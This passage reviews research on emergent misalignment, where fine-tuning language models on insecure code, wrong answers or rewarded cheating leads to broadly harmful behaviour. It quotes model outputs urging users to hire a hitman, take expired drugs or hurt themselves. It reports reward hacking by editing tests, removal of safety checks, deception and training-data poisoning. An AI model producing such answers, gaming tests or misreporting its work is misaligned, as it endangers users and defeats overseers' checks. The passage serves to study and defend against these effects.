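Betley and colleagues call the broad misalignment that follows training on insecure code "emergent misalignment". They first reported it in February 2025 and published a fuller study in Nature in January 2026.

### Harmful answers from a model trained on code

The researchers took 6,000 requests for short Python programs and removed every mention of security. They paired each request with insecure code, with no comment, explanation or warning. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Owain Evans, who supervised the research, described the user in these examples as a novice with a simple request. Evans called the replies malicious because such a user might run the code.

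GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before being fine-tuned on these examples. Afterward, as expected, it did so more than 80% of the time on new coding requests.

The model also unexpectedly gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When a user mentioned being bored, it suggested searching the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that could make them woozy. When asked for philosophical thoughts about humans and AIs, it wrote that "Humans should be enslaved by AI". It advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. None of the 6,000 replies in the training data contained advice or opinions. On the eight test questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

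These percentages depend on the judge, which was also GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if the judge scored its alignment below 30 out of 100. The coherence filter kept wrong answers that made sense as replies.

Nature published its referees' reports and the researchers' replies as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. One referee doubted the judge's scoring of answers. The researchers replied that they had tested the judge on a different model, which they had told either to be evil or to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that the scores differed clearly between the two instructions. They also read answers themselves and broadly agreed with the judge, though they found some mistakes. The same referee asked whether the harmful answers appeared only because the researchers had sampled with a lot of randomness. The misalignment persisted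 when they reduced the randomness.

The effect was much stronger in more capable OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and the small GPT-4o-mini hardly gave any. This works against saboteurs who fear powerful AI, because insecure code caused the most misalignment in the models that worry them most.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found a smaller effect. Their model gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The result depended heavily on the question. On the question asking for one wish, the model's average alignment score was 32 points lower than that of the model trained on secure code, but on the question about the husband it was only 2 points lower. So the effect in GPT-4o is real, but the 20% rate is not a fixed property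 of the model. Many smaller open models show no consistent effect.

Misalignment also appeared later in training than the insecure code did. Betley and colleagues tested several copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model from Alibaba, every ten training steps. The alignment of the copies trained on secure and insecure code began to diverge at around step 40, but the insecure group was already writing less secure programs by then. After that, the copies trained on insecure code kept getting better at the training task and more misaligned, so the researchers doubted that stopping training early would prevent the misalignment.

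Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic. In five of the seven training runs in which open models became misaligned, they found an earlier version of the model that had learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding task and showed no detectable misalignment. They couldn't inspect earlier versions of GPT-4o, so they made each training adjustment much smaller. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all the task performance. But a developer who doesn't know the data is flawed may have no reason to use an earlier version or make smaller adjustments.

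### What the controls rule out

Further training of any kind can weaken a model's safety, as the experiments with junk posts showed. To check for this, Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on secure answers to the same kind of coding requests. The resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers, so the security weaknesses caused the effect rather than the training on thousands of short programs.

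This comparison is less clean in some other models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on the same two datasets. The average alignment score of Qwen3, another Alibaba model, fell from 93.1 to 82.1 after training on secure code and to 61.0 after training on insecure code. The decline from secure code was therefore about a third as large as the decline from insecure code.

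Another control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users openly asked for insecure code and gave a harmless reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Betley and colleagues found almost no misalignment in these models either, which shows that the code alone doesn't determine the outcome. They suggest that the assistant's perceived intent matters. The assistant is helping when it gives insecure code to someone who asks for it to use in a class, but it puts a novice at risk when it gives them the same code without a warning.

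The control also addresses another of the referee's concerns, that words in the insecure code such as "exploit", "kill" or "payload" might set off the harmful answers. Models trained on the same code, requested for teaching, did not become misaligned in the same way. Betley and colleagues also replied that "exploit" and "kill" never appear in the code and "payload" appears five times.

The referee also questioned the explanation based on intent. The model might not detect deception, and the harmless wording of the teaching requests might keep its behaviour harmless. The control doesn't rule out either explanation, because the requests change both the apparent intent and the wording.

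Later evidence also shows that the control rules out less than it first seemed to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 after training it on the teaching examples. The model gave misaligned answers when the test questions included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. So in GPT-4.1, asking for the code openly seems to have hidden the misalignment on ordinary questions rather than prevented it. The original control used GPT-4o, which is less prone to the effect.

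### Why this is not just a loss of refusals

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, but earlier research had shown that a little fine-tuning can undo this, leaving the model "jailbroken". To test whether insecure code had merely jailbroken GPT-4o, Betley and colleagues trained other copies to accept harmful requests. These copies complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment when users asked harmless questions.

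The models trained on insecure code behaved in almost the opposite way. Evans reports that they mostly refused harmful requests. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the model refused 98.1% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the original GPT-4o, but it gave much worse answers to innocent questions.

The two failures put different people at risk. A jailbroken model helps someone who already wants to do harm, which researchers call misuse. A model trained on insecure code may harm a user who only wanted help with boredom. A developer who tested only whether models refuse harmful requests would find almost nothing wrong with the model trained on insecure code.

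The referee doubted that this was new. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusals, so the referee thought it unsurprising that a narrow dataset could make a model unlearn refusal in general. Betley and colleagues replied that this objection confuses misuse with misalignment. The measurements support them, since the model still refused almost every harmful request, which it would not have done if it had mainly lost its refusals.

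### Base models are affected too

Emergent misalignment might depend on post-training. For example, a model that has learned in detail how a good assistant behaves might find it easier to learn the opposite. To test this, Betley and colleagues trained the base model of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the secure and insecure code.

The test questions, rephrased as programming tasks, asked the models to complete a small web application. The models trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers, but those trained on insecure code often did. For example, when asked to write the application's reply to a bored user, one of them told the user to hurt themselves. That is not a security flaw, so the model was doing more than repeating the kind of flaw it had learned.

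In this setting, the base models were even more misaligned than post-trained models trained on the same insecure code. But the comparison is unreliable. The referee thought the web application resembled the training data too closely to count as evidence of broad misalignment, and the post-trained models were also more misaligned there than on plain questions. Betley and colleagues urge caution about the exact rates. They note that a judge could count a program that displays the message "join my cult" as insecure code, as misalignment or as both.

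OpenAI researchers reached a similar conclusion without using a base model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They used a version of GPT-4o that had learned to answer every request and had never received safety training. It could hold a normal conversation, so they didn't need to disguise their questions as programming tasks. After fine-tuning on flawed examples, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did. Insecure code must therefore do more than remove safety training, since it also misaligns models that never had any.

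### What happened to competence

Betley and colleagues told the referees, without citing benchmark scores, that their models showed no noticeable loss of capability or knowledge and instead used their knowledge to give the most harmful answer.

Costa and Vicente tested whether training on insecure code lowered four models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. They gave each model 228 questions and asked every question ten times. No model showed a statistically detectable loss. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2.3 points lower after the training, which could be chance, and Qwen3.5 scored higher. With so few questions, the test could have missed a loss of a few points, but not a very large one.

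The same models' answers to the eight open questions changed far more. GPT-4o scored the answers out of 100. The table shows the average scores for the original model, then after training on secure code, then after training on insecure code.

| Model | Alignment (original / secure / insecure) | Coherence (original / secure / insecure) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 / 93.6 / 41.9 | 99.2 / 95.5 / 80.1 |
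| GPT-4o | 93.2 / 95.7 / 67.7 | 99.5 / 98.4 / 95.8 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 / 82.1 / 61.0 | 98.8 / 45.6 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 / 83.5 / 53.5 | 96.7 / 76.7 / 42.5 |

GPT-4o is the clearest case of a model that lost alignment but kept its competence. Its alignment score fell by more than 25 points, while its answers remained coherent and its knowledge score hardly changed. It also gave 300 correct answers out of 300 on a simple instruction-following test that required looking up numbers in a table. GPT-4.1 lost twice as much alignment as GPT-4o, but its answers also became less coherent.

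The two Qwen models are much weaker evidence. Both lost much of their coherence, and Qwen3 lost slightly more after training on secure code than on insecure code. They could still choose the right letter in a multiple-choice test but often couldn't answer an open question sensibly, a loss of competence that MMLU doesn't measure. Costa and Vicente also trained DeepSeek-V3.1 but excluded it, because it answered most questions with code and the judge could score only 18 of its 240 answers after training on insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports a similar problem with Qwen-Coder-32B, which gave incoherent answers 33% of the time after training on insecure code.

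None of these tests measures programming ability. No one seems to have published how often the misaligned models' programs work, which is the result saboteurs would most want to know. The models did become worse programmers in one respect, since most of their code was now insecure.

The scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs, are harder to interpret. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misaligned models in the original experiment answered only 47.4% of the questions correctly. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, GPT-4o scored 75.5% before fine-tuning, 83.0% after training on secure code and 63.5% after training on insecure code.

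A model can fail such a question from incompetence, because it doesn't know the answer, or from dishonesty, because it gives an answer it knows is false. Dishonesty fits the other results better. GPT-4o kept nearly all of its MMLU score, and training on secure code raised its TruthfulQA score, so learning to write short programs did not erase the relevant facts. On a separate test of deception, Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure model scored 26.9%, about half the original model's 51.4%.

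This is still indirect evidence, because MMLU and TruthfulQA contain different questions. A better test would be to ask the model for the same facts in several ways and see whether it can still produce the right answer. Until someone does this, it is probably best to treat the fall in TruthfulQA accuracy as mostly a loss of honesty, and counting it again as a loss of knowledge would be a mistake.

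### Misalignment from rewards

In the experiments so far, researchers trained a model to imitate flawed answers. In training with rewards, a grader that scores bad answers higher can teach a model bad behaviour without giving it an example to copy.

Wang and colleagues tested this on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They trained copies of it on coding tasks or on questions about health, law or car maintenance, rewarding some copies for insecure code or wrong answers and others for correct answers. As training continued, the copies rewarded for bad answers became more misaligned on unrelated questions and less coherent. The researchers therefore compared the latest versions that were still incoherent less than 5% of the time. Among these, the copies rewarded for bad answers were still significantly misaligned in many of the subjects. A version of o3-mini without safety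 training was affected substantially more.

This result makes it less likely that the model simply absorbs malice from the wording of its training examples, because a reward is only a number and contains far less information than 6,000 written answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that training can easily cause broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

No developer would reward wrong answers on purpose, but they can do so by accident if a test is faulty. For example, a model that is rewarded when a program passes all its tests may edit the tests, if it can, instead of fixing the program. Getting a high score without doing the task properly is called reward hacking.

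Models learn reward hacking quite easily. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on programming tasks that it could cheat on. Before and after this training, they gave it other tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%.

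Evidence is mixed on whether the habit spreads beyond the tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a model from the o3-mini family on real programming problems with a grader that did not detect when the model changed the tests. By the end, the model tried to cheat about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did. Yet both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which defined misalignment more narrowly than the Nature study's test did, counting only malicious, illegal or unethical answers.

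More specific tests did find a difference. The model that cheated was more likely to claim to have an answer to a question that required tools it didn't have. It was also more likely to remove safety checks when that would make a system more efficient. GPT-4o behaved similarly after fine-tuning on examples of cheating, and also invented more facts about events too recent for it to know. A model can therefore become less honest and still score perfectly on a test for open malice.

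According to Schreiber and Goldstein, training on examples of cheating at harmless tasks caused emergent misalignment. The examples came from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that Taylor, Chua and colleagues published in 2025. Each task reveals how the grader will score the answer, and the scoring is easy to exploit. Khursheed and colleagues give the example of a thank-you note that earns points for phrases such as "grateful", so a model can score well by repeating them. The misalignment was weak or absent in two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

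The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that reward hacking in the training Anthropic uses for its products could also cause emergent misalignment. The misalignment came from the developer's own reward system, without an outsider supplying malicious examples. According to Dubiński and colleagues, one such model remained misaligned in some contexts after later training on human feedback.

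Flawed data can also make a model more likely to cheat later. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa describes a small test environment where a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer. The environment records both whether the check passed and whether the answer was right. When 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating, the model learned to cheat, and the habit resurfaced during later training with rewards. Khalifa did not test for broad misalignment, but the experiment shows how a habit learned from a small amount of flawed data could survive training meant to make a model more competent. The model's test scores could even rise, because cheating lets it pass tests it should fail.

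## Why a narrow flaw spreads to unrelated behaviour

The insecure programs contain nothing like the harmful answers, so those answers must draw on something the model learned earlier. Researchers have proposed four explanations:

- Fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining.
- Becoming harmful in general is easier to learn than becoming harmful only in code.
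- The model's internal patterns for insecure code and for malice overlap.
- The change works like an inference about what the author of the code intends.

More than one of these can be true, and the first has the best evidence.

### A malicious character inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept usually corresponds to a pattern across many of these numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to break the activations into such patterns, called features. It has a huge number of features but can use only a few at a time, which tends to make each one match something a person can recognise.

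Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's base model, because they suspected that the important features form during pretraining. They gave GPT-4o the same 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on flawed examples, and measured how much each feature's average activity changed. They then tested the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most to see which ones affect behaviour.

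To test a feature, they "steered" the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's pattern to the activations while the model answers:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the list of activations, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The researchers limited α so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent.

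Of the ten features that affected misalignment most, the strongest is called "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, gives examples including German airmen in the Second World War joking about firing on a crowd. The feature also responds to prompts that ask a model to play a character to get around its safety training. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

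Strengthening the toxic persona feature made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, without any fine-tuning. Weakening it made misaligned models behave better. According to OpenAI, this almost completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code but worked less well on a model trained to give bad legal information. Steering models this way is also imprecise, according to the summary, and the steered answers were sometimes incoherent or broke off.

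The change in the feature's activity after fine-tuning also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. The activity rose in the model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, although that model had passed the main misalignment test. Some models' written reasoning reflected the change. After training that rewarded bad answers, versions of o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", whereas the original had often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

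In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in open models. They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and evading restrictions became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity became less active. Steering a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening a feature for the assistant's role in a misaligned Llama model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

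Pushing a model hard in any direction might make it misbehave, so Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with randomly chosen features. These almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. Only about a fifth of the features chosen for their apparent meaning produced such answers, so a feature with a sinister description does not necessarily cause misalignment.

Steering shows that a feature can cause misalignment, but fine-tuning might cause it in some other way. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this possibility by removing persona directions from a model while it was learning. To find the directions, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical,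 the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while continually removing these directions from its activations. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions only after fine-tuning, while the model answered questions, eliminated about a third of the misalignment. So in this model the persona directions seem necessary for misalignment to develop, but they may not be the only way it is expressed afterwards.

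The intervention also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on. It may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, or prevented learning more generally, instead of blocking only the spread to other subjects. Nadaf's results also come from a single model.

"Evil persona" is a convenient label for what is probably a group of related tendencies rather than a single malicious character. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could behave very differently.

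*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its models seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples, but the researchers then noticed that the good and bad examples differed in length. When they made the lengths comparable, they could again push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. The result is a good reason to distrust experiments that don't control for superficial differences in the data. It is less damaging to the steering experiments, in which random features had almost no effect.

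### What the examples imply about the assistant

The persona explanation leaves open why fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character when the examples only require insecure code. Marks and colleagues predict that training an assistant to give a particular answer to a particular request makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a function that copies a file. The assistant writes one that works but also lets every user of the computer read and change the copy, and it gives no warning. The model is trained on thousands of answers like this. Three descriptions of the assistant could explain these answers, and the table shows what each implies for new requests.

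| Description | A new coding request | Adding up a household budget | A user who is bored |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I write bad code" | Hidden weakness | Correct total | Harmless suggestion |
| "I am careless" | Sometimes a hidden weakness | Sometimes a wrong total | Harmless but perhaps unhelpful suggestion |
| "I harm users" | Hidden weakness | Wrong total, if it would hurt the user | Dangerous suggestion |

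Carelessness explains the examples poorly because the weaknesses appear so consistently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless assistant leaves a serious weakness in 30% of its programs, while either other kind of assistant does so in 90%. Each insecure program then makes carelessness three times less likely relative to either alternative. After ten such programs, carelessness is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times less likely.

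Examples of insecure code don't favour either "I write bad code" or "I harm users" as a description of the model. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two descriptions after an example are the odds before it, multiplied by how likely one description makes the example relative to the other. Both predict insecure code equally well, so the odds stay the same however many programs the model is trained on, and whichever description was more plausible at the start remains so.

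Pretraining may well make a model more likely to learn "I harm users" than "I write bad code". Novels, news and forums contain many people who deceive and hurt others in all sorts of ways, and very few who secretly sabotage code but are otherwise kind and honest. If the model moves towards the more familiar character, it also picks up that character's behaviour outside code. A model that had learned only "I write bad code" would answer the bored user as before, but one that had learned "I harm users" could suggest looking for expired drugs.

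The comparison with Bayes' rule is only an analogy, since training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the examples more probable and doesn't literally apply the rule. But the analogy explains why the same code has much less effect when users request it for teaching, since the code is then no longer evidence of ill intent.

Models can also take on a broad identity from examples that contain nothing harmful. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with defensible but right-leaning answers. The model's answers moved to the right on most of the other subjects tested, such as criminal justice. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved them to the left. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so the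 training changed the model's apparent views with almost no measured loss of competence.

However, when the researchers asked leading questions designed to draw out extreme views, the right-leaning model became more extreme on questions aimed at the far left as well as the far right. A model that had simply adopted a conservative identity shouldn't become more extreme on the far-left questions. Fine-tuning may also have made it more willing to go along with whatever the question suggested.

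Nadaf tested the role of intent more directly by calculating the first adjustment that training would make. In 69% of 75 groups of test questions, insecure code written in response to an ordinary request pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than identical code requested for teaching did. But the difference was only about 7% of the total push, and ordinary chat pushed the model in the same direction even more strongly, so something other than intent accounted for most of the effect. After full training, apparent intent did not have the expected effect on this model's answers. Versions trained on ordinary requests gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on teaching requests.

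Dubiński and colleagues found another limit in a different experiment, with training data that led models to identify as Hitler. They added an instruction to the training prompts to answer as a well-known twentieth-century person might, which gave the answers an innocent explanation. Misaligned answers fell from 11% to 2% on ordinary questions but rose to 13% with some test prompts. The stated purpose of a training example therefore seems to affect both whether and when a model behaves badly.

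### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of narrow solution with general misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that the general solution is more stable, achieves a lower loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text. This would explain why training tends to find the general solution even though the examples don't require it.

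Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution in another way. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct repeatedly on risky financial advice, varying the schedule that set the size of the training adjustments over time. They hoped one version would learn the advice as well as another but stay better aligned on other subjects. Some versions seemed to, but the differences shrank as the team tested more answers. This supports the idea that the narrow solution is hard to reach, although they tried only a few kinds of schedule on one model and one dataset.

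If different kinds of bad data all lead to the same general solution, they should also change models in similar ways. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different harmful tasks changed models' weights in very similar directions. Nadaf compared three models that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. After subtracting the changes common to any fine-tuning, Nadaf found that the remaining changes in the models' activations had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.11 for random changes.

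Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, transferred such a change to a model that had not been trained on bad data. They measured how fine-tuning on insecure code shifted the activations of Qwen3.5-27B, then added the average shift to the original model. The altered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, from malware to bad financial advice. But most of the test questions were harmful requests, so the result is clearer evidence that the model refuses less than that it harms users who ask innocent questions.

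Narrow learning does seem possible for a while. Early versions of the model in Schreiber and Goldstein's study had learned most of the insecure-coding task without becoming misaligned, which is hard to explain if the broad solution is always easier. Perhaps a model can learn most of the task narrowly, and the broad solution helps only when training pushes for an even closer fit. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as training loss fell, which is consistent with this explanation, but no one seems to have tested it directly.

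### Overlapping features

A feature is a direction in a model's activations, and a model has far more features than it can keep separate. Vetter and colleagues' dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, contains 32 times as many features as there are numbers in each list of activations. Many of the directions must therefore partly overlap, which researchers call superposition.

If the directions of two features have a similarity of 0.2, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical, strengthening the first by 10 units also strengthens the second by 2. Training that strengthens a feature for insecure code could therefore strengthen a nearby feature for malice, even though no example mentions malice.

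Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose this as the cause of emergent misalignment. In Vetter and colleagues' summary, training data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment when its features lie close to toxic features. Graham and colleagues add, citing other research, that what occurs together in a model's training data determines which features interfere with each other. For example, pretraining text that often mentions security weaknesses alongside crime and deception could bring the corresponding features closer together.

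This explanation doesn't depend on any judgement about the author's character, but it can be combined with the persona explanation if the nearby feature represents a persona. It also makes a somewhat different prediction, that some data with no sign of ill intent should cause harm too because its features happen to lie close to harmful ones.

### Tracing harmful answers back to insecure code

In research published in October 2026, Reddy and colleagues looked for a direct link between individual programs and harmful answers by comparing the gradients of the two. An example's gradient describes how training on it would adjust each of the model's internal numbers. If an insecure program and an answer praising tyranny have similar gradients, training on the program should also make the answer more likely, even if the two texts share no words.

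The researchers used two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the clearly misaligned answers. Then they calculated how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs matched the gradients of those answers.

When an insecure program was compared with a secure one, both picked at random, the insecure program matched the harmful answers more closely 60.4% of the time in the Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in the Mistral model. Chance would give 50%. The two sets of programs look very similar, so this suggests that the security weaknesses themselves push the models towards the harmful answers. The link is strong in Mistral but weak in Qwen.

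These figures don't show that any particular program caused any particular answer. The models were already misaligned when the team calculated the gradients, so fine-tuning may have created some of the similarity. A better test would be to remove the closest-matching programs, retrain the original model and see whether it still becomes misaligned.

Reddy and colleagues ran a similar removal test, but on jailbreaks. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3, an ordinary post-training dataset, that best matched a collection of unsafe answers. An automated attack then succeeded 37% of the time against a small Qwen model trained on the remaining data, compared with 47.7% after training on the full dataset. In one part of the dataset, the removed examples more often included Python programs that had crashed. A crash shows no ill intent, so this fits the overlap explanation better than the intent explanation,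 though Reddy and colleagues call such patterns only suggestive.

### What this predicts about sabotage

If the persona and intent explanations are right, flawed data should damage alignment most when it appears to show the assistant deliberately harming its user. A stranger's mistake in a public file should do much less damage. The model may learn from the file that such mistakes are common, and so write worse code itself, but the file is weak evidence about the character of an assistant that doesn't exist yet. If so, Poison Fountain's buggy code is less likely to cause broad misalignment than the dataset used by Betley and colleagues, in which an assistant repeatedly put novices at risk.

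Text written by strangers can still change an assistant's behaviour if it describes the assistant. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Tice and colleagues' invented documents about badly behaved AI probably worked the same way.

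*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether bad advice affects a model differently when it is presented as an assistant's words rather than someone else's, though it involved no training. The researchers put eight pieces of bad financial or sports advice in a prompt to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked it unrelated questions. When the advice appeared as examples of an assistant's answers, the rate of misaligned answers was about 30 percentage points higher than when the same advice appeared as reference documents, where the rate stayed below 1%.

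Further experiments showed that whether the assistant was the author mattered less than whether the prompt invited the model to continue the behaviour. A record of the assistant's earlier bad answers led to misaligned answers only 3.9% of the time. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised this to 52.3%, and raised the rate for documents from zero to 68%. The gap between examples and documents was smaller in xAI's Grok 4.1, at about 11 percentage points for financial advice, and several other models showed no gap. The experiments therefore support the prediction for how some models respond to a prompt, but a prompt doesn't change a model permanently as training does.

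Vetter and colleagues tested the effect of training on text that activates the misaligned persona features. They searched a million web pages from the Olmo 3 project's corpus for those that activated the features most, and found many stories and descriptions of villains, domination and abuse. They turned these pages into training examples by writing a matching question for each and using the human-written text, lightly cleaned up, as the answer. At most 4.6% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned, and 32% of the answers in that case were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the share of misaligned answers reached 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherent.

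This suggests that training an assistant on text about villains is not enough to make it villainous. But both versions presented the text as the assistant's answer, so the experiment didn't compare text attributed to the assistant with text attributed to someone else. The new answers also differed from the human ones in format and wording, and Vetter and colleagues could not tell which mattered. Many of the models trained on human text had also become too incoherent to show much coherent misalignment.

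Evidence from other human-written answers is mixed. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on such data only when the model had also become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. Answers that readers had voted down caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but even the popular ones caused some. The people who wrote the unpopular answers were presumably mistaken more often than malicious, so training a model to give other people's mistakes as its own replies may do some harm.

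The prediction about public code therefore remains largely untested. A proper test would train two models on the same flawed code, presented as an assistant's answers in one case and as strangers' files in the other, give both the same post-training, and then compare their alignment. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

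## Which flawed data cause misalignment and which do not

Poison Fountain reportedly spreads ordinary-looking code with logic errors, whereas the experiments that revealed emergent misalignment used insecure code. No one appears to have fine-tuned a model on programs whose only fault is that they give wrong results and then asked it unrelated questions. The closest evidence comes from data that resemble buggy code in some respect, mainly wrong answers to mathematics problems and mistakes that people made without meaning harm.

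### Subtle and obvious errors

A logic error is a wrong answer that looks right. Wang and colleagues compared such answers with blatantly wrong ones, though not in code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and science. GPT-4o answered each question three times, once correctly, once with an obvious error and once with a subtle one. Many of the obvious errors were cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtle ones contained more technical detail and were harder to notice.

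Fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers, including those in mathematics and science, made GPT-4o misaligned on unrelated questions, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. On average, subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The scoring may partly explain this, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the judge counted as incoherent. Even so, errors can still cause misalignment when they are hard to notice, as Poison Fountain's bugs are supposed to be.

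Every answer in these sets was wrong because the researchers had asked for wrong answers, so the errors were as consistent as the weaknesses in the insecure code. A collection of programs with honest mistakes, by contrast, would also contain plenty of correct code.

Domingues and colleagues got a milder result when they fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on a different set of about 8,000 wrong mathematics answers. They asked the models the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. The average share of misaligned answers rounded to zero, both after this training and after training on insecure code.

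Tests of specific kinds of misbehaviour did find harm. Domingues and colleagues measured each change as a fraction of how much worse the model could have become:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is how often the original model misbehaves and r′ is how often the fine-tuned model does. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31 on this scale, so a model that deceived half the time before would do so about 65% of the time afterwards. The deception test pressures a model to deny a fact given in its instructions. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18. An example of discrimination is using a stereotype to guess which of two people did something.

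The wrong answers also lowered competence, but almost entirely in mathematics. Average scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, fell by 22.6 points. Scores on science questions fell by 0.3 points, and scores for following instructions rose by 0.7. Training on insecure code lowered the three scores by 2.6, 0.4 and 0.6 points respectively.

If buggy code works the same way, it would make a model a worse programmer and somewhat less honest, but not openly malicious. This is conjecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and part of the drop in GSM8K scores may reflect a habit of answering wrongly rather than a loss of ability.

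### Errors made by people

Most flawed code on the public web comes from programmers who were trying to get it right. To test the effects of such data, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 functions from public code that had real security weaknesses. GPT-4o wrote a suitable request for each function. The researchers also used 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions, and 1,876 faulty questions and answers on other subjects, with problems such as a missing graph. For comparison, they trained other copies on good data of the same kinds.

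After only 5 to 10 training steps, the models started to give incoherent answers, some of which were also misaligned. Incoherence and misalignment increased together. Among versions of the models that were rarely incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned, regardless of the dataset.

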